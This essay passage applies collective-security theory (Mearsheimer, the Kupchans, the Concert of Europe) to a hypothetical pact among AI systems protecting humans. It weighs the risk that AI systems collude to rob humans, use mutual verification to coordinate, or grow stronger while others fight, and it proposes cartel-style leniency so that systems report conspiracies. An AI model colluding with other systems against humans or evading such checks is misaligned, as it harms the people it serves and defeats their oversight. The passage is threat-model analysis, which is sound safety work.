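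This objection would be much weaker if AI systems could reliably check one another's intentions instead of relying on trust. The Concert of Europe offers a modest historical parallel. The political scientist Dan Lindley argues that its main benefit as an institution was to make the powers more transparent to one another, which helped them bargain.

But an AI pact would be meant to protect humans, who would not be members and would probably be the least able to check whether the members' promise was sincere. Mearsheimer warned that states which neglect the balance of power and rely on collective security will be in deep trouble if it fails. Verification could let the AI systems trust one another's promises and still leave humans in the danger he described.

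George Downs and Keisuke Iida examined the theoretical case against collective security in a chapter of *Collective Security beyond the Cold War*. Mearsheimer cites them among scholars who think a few states can stay out as long as the members can still overwhelm any attacker. He objects that those states may grow stronger while others do the fighting, and later turn to conquest. According to the book as a whole, collective security has the same limits as alliances and other joint action, and how serious those limits are depends on a system's design and setting.

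That argument applies fairly well to AI systems. The six-system pact can work with only three willing guarantors, and good design could make it much more reliable. Mearsheimer's warning about states that stay out also applies, because a system that leaves the fighting to others can spend its resources on becoming stronger. However, members of an alliance usually want protection for themselves, so showing that AI systems could cooperate as well as allies do would not show that they would cooperate on behalf of humans.

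Charles and Clifford Kupchan doubted that ideal collective security was achievable and recommended a concert for Europe after the Cold War. In their 1995 reply to Mearsheimer, *The Promise of Collective Security*, they argued that organised opposition to an aggressor is better than leaving each state to balance for itself. They reasoned that if some members failed to act, the states under direct threat could form roughly the coalition they would have formed without collective security. Mearsheimer had argued that a concert is not even a weak form of collective security, because its members follow their own interests and the balance of power.

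The Kupchans' argument is persuasive for members that keep their own defences, but humans might have no coalition to fall back on if a pact failed. A partial pact could still help humans, because without one AI systems would oppose an attacker only when it also threatened AI systems. But the systems could also learn to act together through the pact, or people could come to believe that they no longer needed the ability to defend themselves.

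Suppose that without a pact humans face a 10% chance of a successful attack by one system and a 1% chance that the systems rob them together. A partial pact that cuts the first risk to 6% would make humans safer only if the second stayed below 5%. Nobody has good estimates of either risk, and better verification among AI systems might increase the second.

Competition authorities often give immunity to the first member of a cartel that confesses, a method that could also help limit collusion among AI systems. In a European case against truck manufacturers, MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel. Idowu and colleagues propose similar treatment for AI agents, with smaller benefits for those that confess later. Each member of a conspiracy against humans would then have a reason to report it before another did. This would not work if the members could prove to one another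 that none would ever confess, or if humans no longer controlled anything the systems wanted to keep.
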